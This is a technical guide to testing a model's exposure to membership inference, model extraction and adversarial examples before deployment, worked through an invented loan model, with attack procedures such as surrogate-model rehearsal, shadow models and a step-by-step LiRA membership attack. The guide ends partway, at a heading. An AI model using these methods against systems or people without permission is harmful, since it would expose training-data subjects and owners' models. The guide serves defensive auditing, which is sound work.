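# Membership inference, model extraction and adversarial examples: testing a model's exposure before deployment

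## The three attacks and the users who can mount them

Membership inference, model extraction and adversarial examples are three ways of attacking a trained machine-learning model that is in use. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the model's training data. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the model err. Anyone who can send inputs to the model under attack (the target model) and read its answers, such as a customer or a website visitor, has enough access to start any of these attacks without a break-in. The owner can run the same attacks first, usually with better access than an outsider. An attack run by or for the owner, with permission and to measure exposure, is a white-hat test.

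### What a query returns

Training starts from a table of past cases. The numerical examples from here on use an invented lender's loan model, trained on a table of 10,000 past loans. Each row gives the outcome, repaid or defaulted, and six facts: the borrower's income, existing debt, years in the current job, years at the current address, missed payments, and the size of the loan. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit the outcomes in the table reasonably well. The parameters then stay fixed, and the lender can score a new applicant without looking at the table again.

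The lender then puts the model on a server behind an interface, usually an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. A web form may sit in front of the API, so that the applicant never notices the model. Each exchange, called a query, sends the model six values and returns an answer. The owner decides how much the answer includes. The interface in this invented example could return only "declined", or the decision with a score (say a 0.23 probability of default, where the lender's limit is 0.20), or both with a list of reasons. Image classifiers return a label, often with a confidence for each possible label. Language models return text, and some providers add the probabilities behind each word. Customers and attackers both get more information per query from a score than from a yes or no.

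### What each attack puts at risk

Membership inference threatens the privacy of the people in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its registry of patients with a rare disease and lets other clinics query it. An insurer who has a man's medical record submits it and gets a more confident prediction than the model gives for similar people outside the registry. Models often fit the records they trained on a little better than new ones, so the insurer concludes that the man is in the registry. Everyone in the registry has the disease, so membership reveals a diagnosis. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses a study of a rare disease as its example. The harm depends heavily on the dataset. Membership in the invented lender's 10,000 loans is much less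 sensitive, because it reveals only that someone once borrowed money.

Model extraction threatens the owner's investment and trade secrets. A rival of the invented lender makes up 5,000 applicants, submits them, stores the scores, and trains a second model to predict the score from the six values. A model trained to reproduce the target's answers is called a surrogate model, or sometimes a substitute, a proxy or a copycat. The rival has avoided the expense of lending money to 10,000 people and waiting to see who paid it back. The rival can also inspect the surrogate at leisure and learn, for instance, how heavily the lender counts a missed payment.

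Adversarial examples can cause a model to make wrong decisions. An applicant whom the invented model scored at 0.23 applies again, raising her stated income from 38,000 to 41,000 and her stated time at her address from two years to nine. Her score drops to 0.18 and the loan is approved, although her ability to repay has not changed. If her income had really risen, the lower score would have shown the model working as intended, so the problem is that the form doesn't match the facts. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

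### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For models that predict or classify, they list three goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. This category includes adversarial examples, which they call evasion attacks. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information. Membership inference and model extraction both belong to this third category, because the field uses "privacy" to cover secret information about the model as well as about the people in its data, where traditional security would use "confidentiality".

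NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the same interface as ordinary users. Gray-box attackers fall in between; one might know the architecture but not the parameters. In everyday use, white-box access simply means access to the parameters, and black-box access means access only to the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. The main reason they give for also analysing white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. An owner already has the parameters and can run such a test immediately.

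Which attacks a person can mount depends on their access. Query access is enough for membership inference and extraction. Black-box evasion also requires control of the input, which every loan applicant has. Data poisoning, in which the attacker plants or alters training records, requires access to the training data, so someone who can only use the interface cannot do it. An employee with a copy of the parameters is a white-box attacker, and if the owner publishes the parameters, anyone can be one.

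### How one attack prepares another

An attacker can use a surrogate to test inputs without sending them to the real model. Trying ten values for each of the invented loan model's six inputs gives a million combinations. A lender would probably notice a million applications from one account. On the surrogate, the same search takes a few minutes of computing, and the lender sees only the one application the attacker finally sends. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attack techniques that the American research organisation MITRE still updates, lists the training of such proxy models under "attack staging" and warns that work done offline is difficult to mitigate.

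The rehearsal helps the attacker only if an input that fools the surrogate also fools the target, which it often does. Several of the papers that Vassilev and colleagues review found that different models trained for the same task have partly overlapping boundaries between classes, so an input pushed across one model's boundary tends to cross the other's. The attacker still has to check, because a poor surrogate of the loan model might approve the altered application while the real model declines it.

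A copy also helps with membership inference, because the attacker knows exactly which records it was trained on but doesn't know whose records were used to train the target. The attacker can compare the copy's outputs on its training records with its outputs on other records, train a second classifier on the difference, and apply that classifier to the target's answers. Again, the result has to carry over from the copy to the target.

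*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) surveys many links between attacks. Poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and an attacker can use membership inference as a step in recovering whole training records. But in one study the survey cites, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training) made later extraction less effective. A model that is easy to copy is more exposed than the extraction result alone suggests, because a copy makes the other attacks easier. An owner who has made copying difficult may still have an evasion problem, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

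### Where the attacks came from

Membership inference was studied in genetics before it was used against machine-learning models. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who holds a person's genetic profile can tell from statistics about pooled genetic data whether that person is in the pool. Statisticians and computer scientists called this a tracing attack before "membership inference" became the usual name.

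The other two attacks both trace back to research on spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied how a sender could get past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence and compares the sum with a limit. Lowd and Meek asked how much of the classifier a sender could reverse-engineer by querying it, which combines extraction and evasion in one problem. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently found a general method of evasion, which follows the model's gradient until the classification flips. The gradient gives, for each input value, the direction and rate at which a small change moves the model's output. This method needs white-box access. Szegedy's group applied it to deep neural networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples".

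Most of the work that followed came from researchers who wrote attack algorithms. Patrick Hall, an applied machine learning practitioner who said he was not a security expert, made a more modest proposal in O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* (2019). He suggested that owners of ordinary predictive models use debugging tools they already have, such as surrogate models and sensitivity analysis, to check their own systems for vulnerabilities. He offered the article as brainstorming about plausible attacks, and it contains no measurements of how well the tools find them.

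### How often attackers use these methods

The best-known case against a commercial product is Proof Pudding, an attack on ProofPoint's e-mail protection system that researchers from Silent Break Security presented at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a filter that gave each word in an e-mail a numerical score and labelled the message as spam if the overall score was too low. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS record, the researchers first built a copycat of the filter, then used what they learned from it to write malicious e-mails that scored well and passed the live system. The attack was therefore extraction followed by evasion, on a product in use. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues group Proof Pudding with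 demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

A second ATLAS record, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, describes a white-hat test in the strict sense. A red team, a group that attacks a system with permission, had the target model and its data. The team crafted evasive inputs offline, checked them against the production system through an exposed API, and then replayed them to evade the live model. The record is good evidence that the method works on a deployed service, but neither case is evidence of how often criminals use it.

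In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then asked a security company for data from its working deep-learning detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector marked some 9,000 pages as uncertain, according to their conference slides; NIST's summary of the case, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. The NIST summary puts the number of adversarial examples that the team identified at 100. The phishers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, which are decades-old tricks that still left the detector uncertain.

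Attacks on face recognition have been similar. Vassilev and colleagues write in their NIST report that ID.me, which several American states used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. Prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a 2.5-million-dollar fraud. Vassilev and colleagues count these as real-world evasion attacks, which they are under a broad definition, although nobody in these accounts needed an optimisation algorithm.

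Part of the explanation is the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on knowing how phishing works. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the attack that used fewer queries took longer to finish. Research papers tend to report the number of queries but not the hours spent. Attackers who "don't compute gradients" may still optimize their attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who picks changes at random, keeps the best one and repeats. An owner who tests only gradient methods would miss that attacker, as well as the woman who adds 3,000 to her income.

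The best figures on how many systems are open to these attacks come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked what a third party could access. Third parties had the access needed for membership inference in 37.3% of cases, for model extraction in 35.3%, for black-box evasion in 34.6% and for white-box evasion in only 4.1%. The survey counted a company's clients as insiders, along with its employees, so these shares may miss systems that are open to paying customers but closed to everyone else.

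Their comparison of query limits deserves a table, because it shows how far the research literature sat from practice.

| Queries a third party may send | Share of systems | Black-box evasion papers | Model extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
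| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of participants did not answer. The paper columns sort published attacks by the number of queries they needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too generous in what they assume attackers can do, and that seems right for systems that allow fewer than 100 queries. But roughly one system in six had no limit, so an attacker could make enough queries for any attack in the table. The figures are what practitioners reported about their own systems in 2023. The sample leans towards Europe, and under 5% of the companies were in finance and insurance, so the figures are not a reliable guide to a lender's exposure.

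More recent work reports few additional incidents. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy draws its real evasion cases from 2020 to 2022. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, argues that gradient attacks are impractical in that setting and cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has seen one. MITRE's July 2026 catalogue labels techniques as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", but these labels don't measure how often the techniques are used. Language models are an exception, since in 2026 their developers reported campaigns to copy them by distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

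We don't know how many attacks are attempted per deployed predictive model per year, or how many go unnoticed. An owner could in principle estimate the rate for evasion, because a falsified application that succeeds may end in a default that somebody investigates. Membership inference and extraction leave much less evidence. A query that tests whether a man is in the disease registry looks the same in the log as a query from his doctor, and a rival who has copied a credit score has no reason to announce it. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

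## Setting up the test: access, attacker, tools and pass marks

A white-hat test needs its own plan. A lender can measure a model's accuracy by counting its errors on cases it has not seen, but this doesn't show how exposed the model is. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning* warns that textbook assessment will not detect the known security weaknesses. The owner has to start the plan before training, because one of the decisions is which records to leave out of the training data.

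From here on, the worked numbers come from a second invented loan model, larger than the six-input one used to explain a query. The lender holds records of 40,000 past loans, with 20 facts (features) about each borrower, and trained the model on a random 20,000 of these records. It is a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. It returns a probability of default, and the lender approves the 80% of applicants who score below 0.20. The model replaced a logistic regression, a simpler method that weights the same 20 features, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability.

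### What the interface gives away

The tester begins by listing everything that comes back from a query, including items nobody thinks of as output, such as error messages and the model's version number. The main levels, with answers from the invented loan model, are these:

| Answer to a query | Example | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | "declined" | Enough to hunt for an input that flips the decision, to train a copy on approvals and refusals, and to run crude membership tests, all at the price of many queries |
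| Rounded score | 0.23 | Shows whether a change to the application helped, so evasion and copying need fewer queries |
| Full probability | 0.2317 | Shows the small differences in confidence that membership tests look for, and makes copying cheaper still |
| Probability with an explanation | 0.2317, of which missed payments contributed 0.06 | Points to the inputs worth changing and reveals part of the model's arithmetic |
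| Parameters | the trees themselves | The attacker already has the copy, and can prepare the other two attacks offline without any query limit |

An attacker can still evade a model that hides its scores. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) includes a test that needs only the model's labels. It moves a patient's record step by step towards a record with the opposite diagnosis and counts the steps until the model's answer changes. Rounding the score is also only a partial defence, because an attacker with enough queries can adjust an input slightly until the rounded score changes, and so recover some of the lost precision.

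Membership attacks probably work better when a model returns a longer list of probabilities, but the evidence has another possible explanation. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same image network on the same photographs, once with 100 narrow categories and once with broad ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of right answers on an equal mix of members and non-members, where guessing gets 50%. Their best attack fell from 81.97% to 74.67% with the broad categories, which they attributed to the shorter list of probabilities. But the gap between the network's accuracy on training photographs and on new ones also shrank, from 38 points to 25, and a smaller gap makes membership harder to detect whatever the model returns. List length hardly matters for the loan model, because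 it has only two outcomes and one probability gives you the other.

### Describing the attacker

The test plan has to specify what the attacker knows, what data he holds, how many queries he can send and how much he can spend. Without these details, the question of whether someone can attack the model is too vague to test.

Two hypothetical attackers are enough for the loan model. One is an applicant who uses the web form, sees only the decision, can apply three times before someone at the lender gets suspicious, and spends nothing. The other is a broker with an account on the lender's partner API, which returns the full probability. He knows all 20 fields and holds several thousand client files of his own. Those files matter because Chen and colleagues assume that a membership attacker has extra data from the same population as the training set, which a broker in the same market has, unlike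 a stranger. Some of the stronger attacks also compare the score with the true outcome, so the plan should specify whether the attacker knows which borrowers repaid.

The query limit should be set per attacker, since one attacker may hold several accounts. If the lender allows 1,000 quotes a month per account, an attacker with ten accounts can get 10,000, which would cost 5,000 dollars at a hypothetical price of 50 cents a quote. Grosse and colleagues found that some systems have no query limit, so the tester should measure the attack's success at several limits, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and report all the results.

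### Why the tester needs more access than the attacker

Security assessments typically test a system from the outside, as a black box, according to Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, a collection of notes from the security company NCC Group. If an attack succeeds in such a test, the owner learns that an outsider can carry it out. If it fails, the model may be sound, or the tester may have used a poor attack.

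There have been many failures of the second sort with image classifiers. Croce and Hein re-attacked more than 50 models with published defences, using AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. As Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*, they found lower robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points, so the original tests had been too weak.

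Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect for membership inference. In what they call audit mode, the tester knows who the members are and uses that knowledge to choose the attack's settings. In attack mode, the tester has to estimate the settings from shadow models, which are trained in the same way as the target but on data whose membership the tester knows. LiRA, a widely used attack, reached 74.15% in audit mode and 67.45% in attack mode on their standard network. On a small four-layer network, an attack based on the spread of the probabilities reached 53.18% in attack mode, close to random guessing. A slightly different attack reached 65.22% on the same network in audit mode, so the lower figure alone would have understated the model's exposure.

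An attack can exceed even the auditor's figure. For a model trained with noise to protect privacy, LiRA did worse in audit mode (50.03%) than in attack mode (54.17%), which should not happen if the auditor's settings were the best available.

The output of boosted trees changes in steps, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Eniolade instead used gradients from a logistic regression fitted to part of the training data. Two boosted-tree models that he had hardened by training them on attacked inputs got perfect robustness scores. Either the hardening worked, or the logistic regression's gradients pointed in useless directions and the attack only added noise. Eniolade says he could not determine which from the evaluation.

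It would help to train a second, deliberately vulnerable model as a control and check that the attack succeeds on it. This is easy to arrange for membership inference. When Chen and colleagues gave 10% of the training photographs wrong labels, which forced the network to memorise them, their best attack's score rose from 81.97% to 87.49%. If an attack can't find members in a model like that, its failure on the real model is no evidence that the real model is safe.

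Testing with this much access exaggerates the danger for systems with tight query limits. It still makes sense to start with the strongest attack and full access, because if that attack has been well checked and fails, the tester can mostly skip the weaker versions. If it succeeds, the tester reduces the attacker's knowledge and query allowance, one change at a time, until the attack resembles the broker's, and reports where it stopped working.

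### Permission, a matching copy and held-back records

Permission for the test should be in writing and name the systems, the dates, the attacks, the highest query rate and a person who can stop the test. Any other company that hosts or supplied the model has to agree too. The document should also say what happens to the results, because they can be sensitive. A working surrogate is a stolen model if it gets outside the organization, and a list of probable members of a disease registry is about as sensitive as the registry itself.

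Most of the testing should run on a copy, so that 10,000 made-up applicants don't end up in the lender's real queue. The copy needs the whole path a query takes: the code that prepares the inputs, the model file, the rounding, any rules that override the score, and the query limits. Testers who load only the model file can report a leak in the fourth decimal place that the real interface rounds away, or miss an error message that appears only in production. Replaying a few hundred logged queries on the copy and comparing its answers with the logged ones will usually reveal a mismatch.

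The copy should also sit on an isolated machine. Many Python libraries save models in a format called pickle, which can carry code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. Anley reports that NCC Group built working exploits of this for several popular libraries. Attack tools can have the same weakness. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox through version 1.20.1, where one component loads model files without the setting that blocks hidden code.

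Held-back records are the only item an owner can't add later. A membership test compares members with non-members, and the two groups must differ only in membership. If the lender trained on all 40,000 loans and then used next year's borrowers as non-members, an attack could succeed merely because incomes had risen. The random split prevents this, as long as nobody tunes the model on the held-back half.

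The number of held-back records limits what the test can measure. The usual strict measure is the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. With 20,000 non-members, that allows 20 false positives. With 200, a single false positive is already a rate of 0.5%, so the test can't measure performance at 0.1%. Holding back half the data leaves less for training, so a real lender might hold back 5,000 records and accept a rougher figure.

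Eniolade's breast-cancer test may have gone wrong at this step. The instructions take its 91 "held-out non-members" from the training portion, and 91 is a fifth of the 455 training records. Unless the target model's own training skipped those 91, both groups are members, and no attack could separate them however much the model leaked. Eniolade does not discuss this possibility. The three breast-cancer models' high marks for membership resistance, from 0.983 to 1.000, would then mean very little.

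### Fixing the pass marks first

A pass mark is a number, set before anyone sees a result, that determines whether the model is acceptable. It has to be set first because one model can produce a wide range of results. Chen and colleagues report 28 figures for their standard network, from 14 attack variants and up to three measures each. The Quantile MIA attack has a higher balanced accuracy than the RMIA attack, 80.53% against 75.26%. But at a 0.1% false-positive rate, Quantile MIA finds only 0.24% of members, while RMIA finds 9.44%, about 39 times as many. A tester who picks the measure afterwards could use true figures to describe this network as either nearly private or badly leaking. People who want to ship a model will tend to find the first description more convincing, often without any intent to deceive.

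The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison. Chen and colleagues tested two methods for making a model forget chosen records, and which method looked better depended on the membership attack they used.

A pass mark should specify the measure, the data and the attacker's limits. For evasion, it must include the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the test allows. Eniolade's logistic regressions scored 0.004 for robustness on the cancer data and 0.767 on intensive-care data. He attributes the difference to the budget, which was 0.15 in raw units for the cancer data and 0.05 in standardised units for the intensive-care data. A change of 0.15 in raw units is negligible for the area of a cell nucleus, which runs to hundreds, but very large for its smoothness, which is a small fraction of one.

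Eniolade rightly fixes his verdicts in advance, but he bases them on a weighted total. Robustness to gradient attacks counts for 35%, membership resistance for 25%, and calibration (whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) and the label-only test for 20% each. A total of 80 or more means "production" and 65 to 80 means "conditional". On these weights, a model that revealed every patient's membership could still score 75 if it did perfectly elsewhere. Setting a separate pass mark for each attack avoids this problem. The scheme comes from a companion preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

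If the lender doesn't know what results are normal, it can retrain the loan model's predecessor, a logistic regression, on the same 20,000 records, test it first, and use the results to set pass marks for the new model. Unlike the marks, the list of attacks should stay open. A tester who thinks of a stronger attack halfway through should run it and judge the result against the same mark.

### Choosing a toolkit

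None of the open toolkits covers everything, and maintenance varies.

| Toolkit | Attacks | Models and data | Upkeep in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Evasion, extraction, membership inference, poisoning | Neural networks, scikit-learn, the main boosted-tree libraries | No release between July 2025 and June 2026 |
| LeakPro | Membership inference, data reconstruction | Tables, images, text; synthetic data | Active, with funding to November 2027 |
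| SACRO-ML | Membership and attribute inference; checks on training settings | Common machine-learning models | Active; version 2.0.1 current in September |
| Privacy Meter | Membership inference | Classification, regression, images, text | Unclear |
| Foolbox | Evasion | Neural networks | Unclear |
| Full-pipeline toolkit of Chen and colleagues | Membership inference, 14 variants | Image classifiers | New; the paper gives no address for the code |

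ART is the broadest of the tools. IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* lists XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost among the libraries it supports, so testers can use it on a boosted-tree loan model. That list is out of date in one respect, because the developers have dropped MXNet and TensorFlow 1, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. People still use ART heavily, and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted 27,716 downloads in 30 days.

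The better-maintained privacy tools come from public-sector projects. SACRO-ML began as AI-SDC, which *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presented as a way to check models trained on confidential data before release. It first assesses the risk from the training settings and then runs simulated attacks, and PyPI's *SACRO-ML* page describes the same two parts. Participants in AI Sweden's *LeakPro* include a university hospital and AstraZeneca, and the project's second phase has a budget of 28 million kronor, according to AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2*. Brannvall, in *News & Updates*, says this phase will extend the tool to generative language models and audits for regulatory compliance.

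Privacy Meter comes from a laboratory at the National University of Singapore, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and nominally covers a wide range of models. Anyone considering it or Foolbox should check when its code was last changed. Talluri's own AUTO-ART reportedly includes more than 50 attacks and a check for misleading gradients, but so far these claims rest on one independent researcher's preprint.

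### AI agents as auditors

An owner without a specialist could give the programming to an AI agent. Eniolade tried this in June 2026 and published the results in July. He gave three language models a trained clinical model, a patient dataset, a command line and written instructions. Each agent had to write code for the four components of his weighted score, combine them and save a report, within 40 commands. The six variants were a logistic regression, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and a hardened boosted-tree model, each on breast-cancer data and on data about deaths in intensive care. Each agent tested every variant three times, making 54 runs.

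Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each earned full marks in all 18 runs, and GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) did so in 11. Five of GPT-4o's seven failures ended without a report, and one left an empty file. In the seventh, the agent got all four components right but added them up incorrectly, reporting a total of 34.84 instead of the reference value of 56.84. This failure is the most worrying because the result looked like a finished audit. The 18 runs cost about 12 dollars with Claude, 8 with GPT-4.1 and 27 with GPT-4o.

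The task was narrower than "security auditor" suggests, because it left out model extraction and the instructions included pseudocode for every other attack, so the agents never had to choose a method. To get full marks, an agent had to match Eniolade's own reference solution to within 5 points on the total and 0.10 on each component. If the 91 non-members were really members, an agent that noticed and corrected this could have lost marks. For a lender, the sensible division is for an agent to write and run the code, and for a person to decide on the data split, the control and the pass marks, and to recompute the totals.

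### The plan for the invented loan model

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Boosted-tree loan model, 20 features, approval below 0.20 |
| Output | Web form: decision only. Partner API: decision and probability to four decimals. No explanations |
| Attackers | Applicant: three applications, no money. Broker: 10,000 queries, 5,000 dollars, several thousand client files |
| Tester's access | Model file, training code, all 40,000 records and their membership |
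| Permission | Signed by the head of credit risk and the hosting company; surrogates and membership lists deleted after review |
| Test system | Isolated copy of the full query path, checked against 300 logged queries |
| Data | 20,000 members and 20,000 non-members; 5,000 recent applications, about 1,000 of them declined |
| Tools | SACRO-ML or LeakPro for membership; ART for evasion; ordinary scikit-learn code for extraction |
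| Controls | An overfitted copy on which the membership attack must succeed; the logistic regression, tested first |
| Membership mark | At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identifies at most 0.5% of members |
| Extraction mark | After 10,000 queries, the surrogate matches fewer than 95% of the model's decisions on the recent applications |
| Evasion mark | At most 5% of declined applicants gain approval when stated income rises by up to 10% and years in the job and at the address by up to two each |
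| If a mark fails | No release until the lender has repaired the model and repeated all three tests |

The membership mark allows an attacker to identify 100 of the 20,000 borrowers while wrongly flagging 20 other people. Random guessing with the same false-positive rate would identify 20 borrowers. The extraction mark allows high agreement because the model approves 80% of applicants, so a "copy" that approves everybody already matches 80% of its decisions. The old logistic regression will match more than that without having copied anything, and the tester should record its agreement rate next to the surrogate's. The evasion budget covers only the three fields that applicants fill in themselves and the invented lender doesn't verify. If the lender started checking payslips, income would drop out of the budget and the same model might pass.

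## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

Training reduces a model's errors on its training records. Much of the improvement carries over to new cases, because similar borrowers tend to behave alike. Testers use a membership test to look for the part that doesn't carry over. They usually measure the error on a record by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave a 0.95 probability of repayment to someone who repaid, the loss is 0.05. If it gave a 0.04 probability of default to someone who defaulted, the loss is 3.2.

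Suppose one borrower in the invented lender's records had a high income, 20 years in the same job and no missed payments, and defaulted anyway. The loan model gives her a 0.04 probability of default if it is trained without her record. If her record is included, the first trees leave a large error on it, later trees correct part of that error, and her probability rises to about 0.20. An ordinary borrower who repaid is far less exposed, because the table holds hundreds of people like him and his score barely changes when his record is added.

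Tables with many columns and few rows are riskier, because almost everyone in them is unusual in some respect. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, prove a version of this for published averages of normally distributed data. If the table has more columns than rows and the averages are accurate enough, an attacker can very probably identify at least one person in it, no matter how the publisher added noise. The theorem could apply to a genetic study with a million markers and a thousand patients, but not to the lender's training data, which has far more rows (20,000) than columns (20).

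### One threshold on the loss

The simplest test needs one query per record and no shadow models. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, classified a record as a member if the model's loss on it was lower than the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. They tested image networks, each trained on half of a sample of 15,000 to 17,500 pictures, and used the other half as non-members.

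The attack found over 99% of the members in each of the three picture collections. Its precision, the share of pictures it flagged as members that were members, was 50.5% on handwritten digits (MNIST), 69.4% on photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) and 87.4% on photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100). Random guessing would give a precision of 50%.

Such a result is better described by the true-positive and false-positive rates, which are the shares of members and non-members that the attack flags, than by precision alone. With equal numbers in each group, a precision of 69.4% means that the attack also flagged about 44% of the non-members. On the digits, it flagged about 97% of the non-members, and so nearly every record.

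Yeom and colleagues also proved that overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on training records and on new ones, is enough to make a membership attack possible. But a model with a small gap can still leak membership. They built a training procedure that leaks it deliberately, by using a secret key to compute fake records from each real record and adding them to the training data. Anyone with the key can test whether a record was used in training by computing the same fake inputs and checking whether the model returns the planted answers. Image networks trained this way revealed membership regardless of their gap and lost very little accuracy. Owners who train models with a supplier's closed software are exposed to this risk.

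### Shadow models and an attack classifier

A tester who doesn't know what pattern to look for can train a second model to find it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models to produce training data for this second model. They queried each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, and labelled the answers "in" or "out". They trained an attack classifier for each of the target's classes on these labelled answers, then applied the classifiers to the target's answers.

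They attacked models from Google's and Amazon's cloud services, as well as neural networks of their own. These are some of the results for the Google models, each trained on 10,000 records:

| Data | Classes | Shadow models | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (Adult) | 2 | 20 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping histories | 2 | 20 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
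| Shopping histories | 10 | 20 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping histories | 100 | 20 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 50 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 10 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The loan model looks most like the census model, where the attack did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suggest this was because the census model had hardly overfitted and because, with only two outcomes, the attacker sees just one number. But overfitting is only part of the explanation. On the 100-class shopping data, the attack's median precision was 94% against the Google model and 84% against one of the Amazon models, even though the Amazon model had a larger gap between training and test accuracy (50 points, compared with 34).

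The attacker can run the attack without real data. In one experiment, Shokri and colleagues generated synthetic shopping histories by changing random entries until the target model assigned fairly high confidence to a class, which took about 156 queries per record. Precision on the 100-class data was still 89.6%, but the attack found only 53% of the members. The broker in the loan example could make only about 64 such records with his 10,000 queries, so his own client files would be much more useful to him.

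### LiRA: comparing a record with and without itself

A tester who uses the loss threshold will classify the unusual defaulter as a non-member even when her record is in the training data, because her loss is about 1.7, far above the average. Her membership is detectable because her loss would have been 3.2 if the model had been trained without her record.

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, measures this difference for each record separately. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, describe the method, which in the loan example works as follows:

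1. Draw a random half of the 40,000 records many times, and train a shadow model on each half. About half of the shadow models will include any given borrower.
2. Take each shadow model's probability *p* for her true outcome and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values from the models that included her, and do the same for the models that didn't.
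4. Query the target about her and convert its answer in the same way, which gives a value *s*.
5. Compute the score: log [ N(*s*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ_out²) ], where N is the height of the normal curve at *s*.
6. Flag her if the score is above a threshold, chosen so that only 0.1% of known non-members exceed it.

Suppose the converted outputs average −1.4 for the shadow models trained with her record and −3.2 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The target model returns 0.1824, which converts to −1.5. Her score is then 5.76, meaning that this output is about 320 times as likely if she was in the training data as if she was not. For the ordinary borrower, the two normal curves are nearly the same, so his score stays close to zero whatever the target returns.

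Offline LiRA, a version that needs less computation, uses only the models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target's answer would be among them. The defaulter's value is 3.4 standard deviations above their average, and only about one such model in 3,000 would give a value that high. The attacker can train these models before he knows whom he wants to test.

LiRA's main drawback is the number of shadow models it requires. Training them can take an impractical amount of compute for a large image network, but a boosted-tree model on 20,000 rows trains in about a minute, so the invented lender can train 128 of them.

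### RMIA: fewer models, and a comparison with other people

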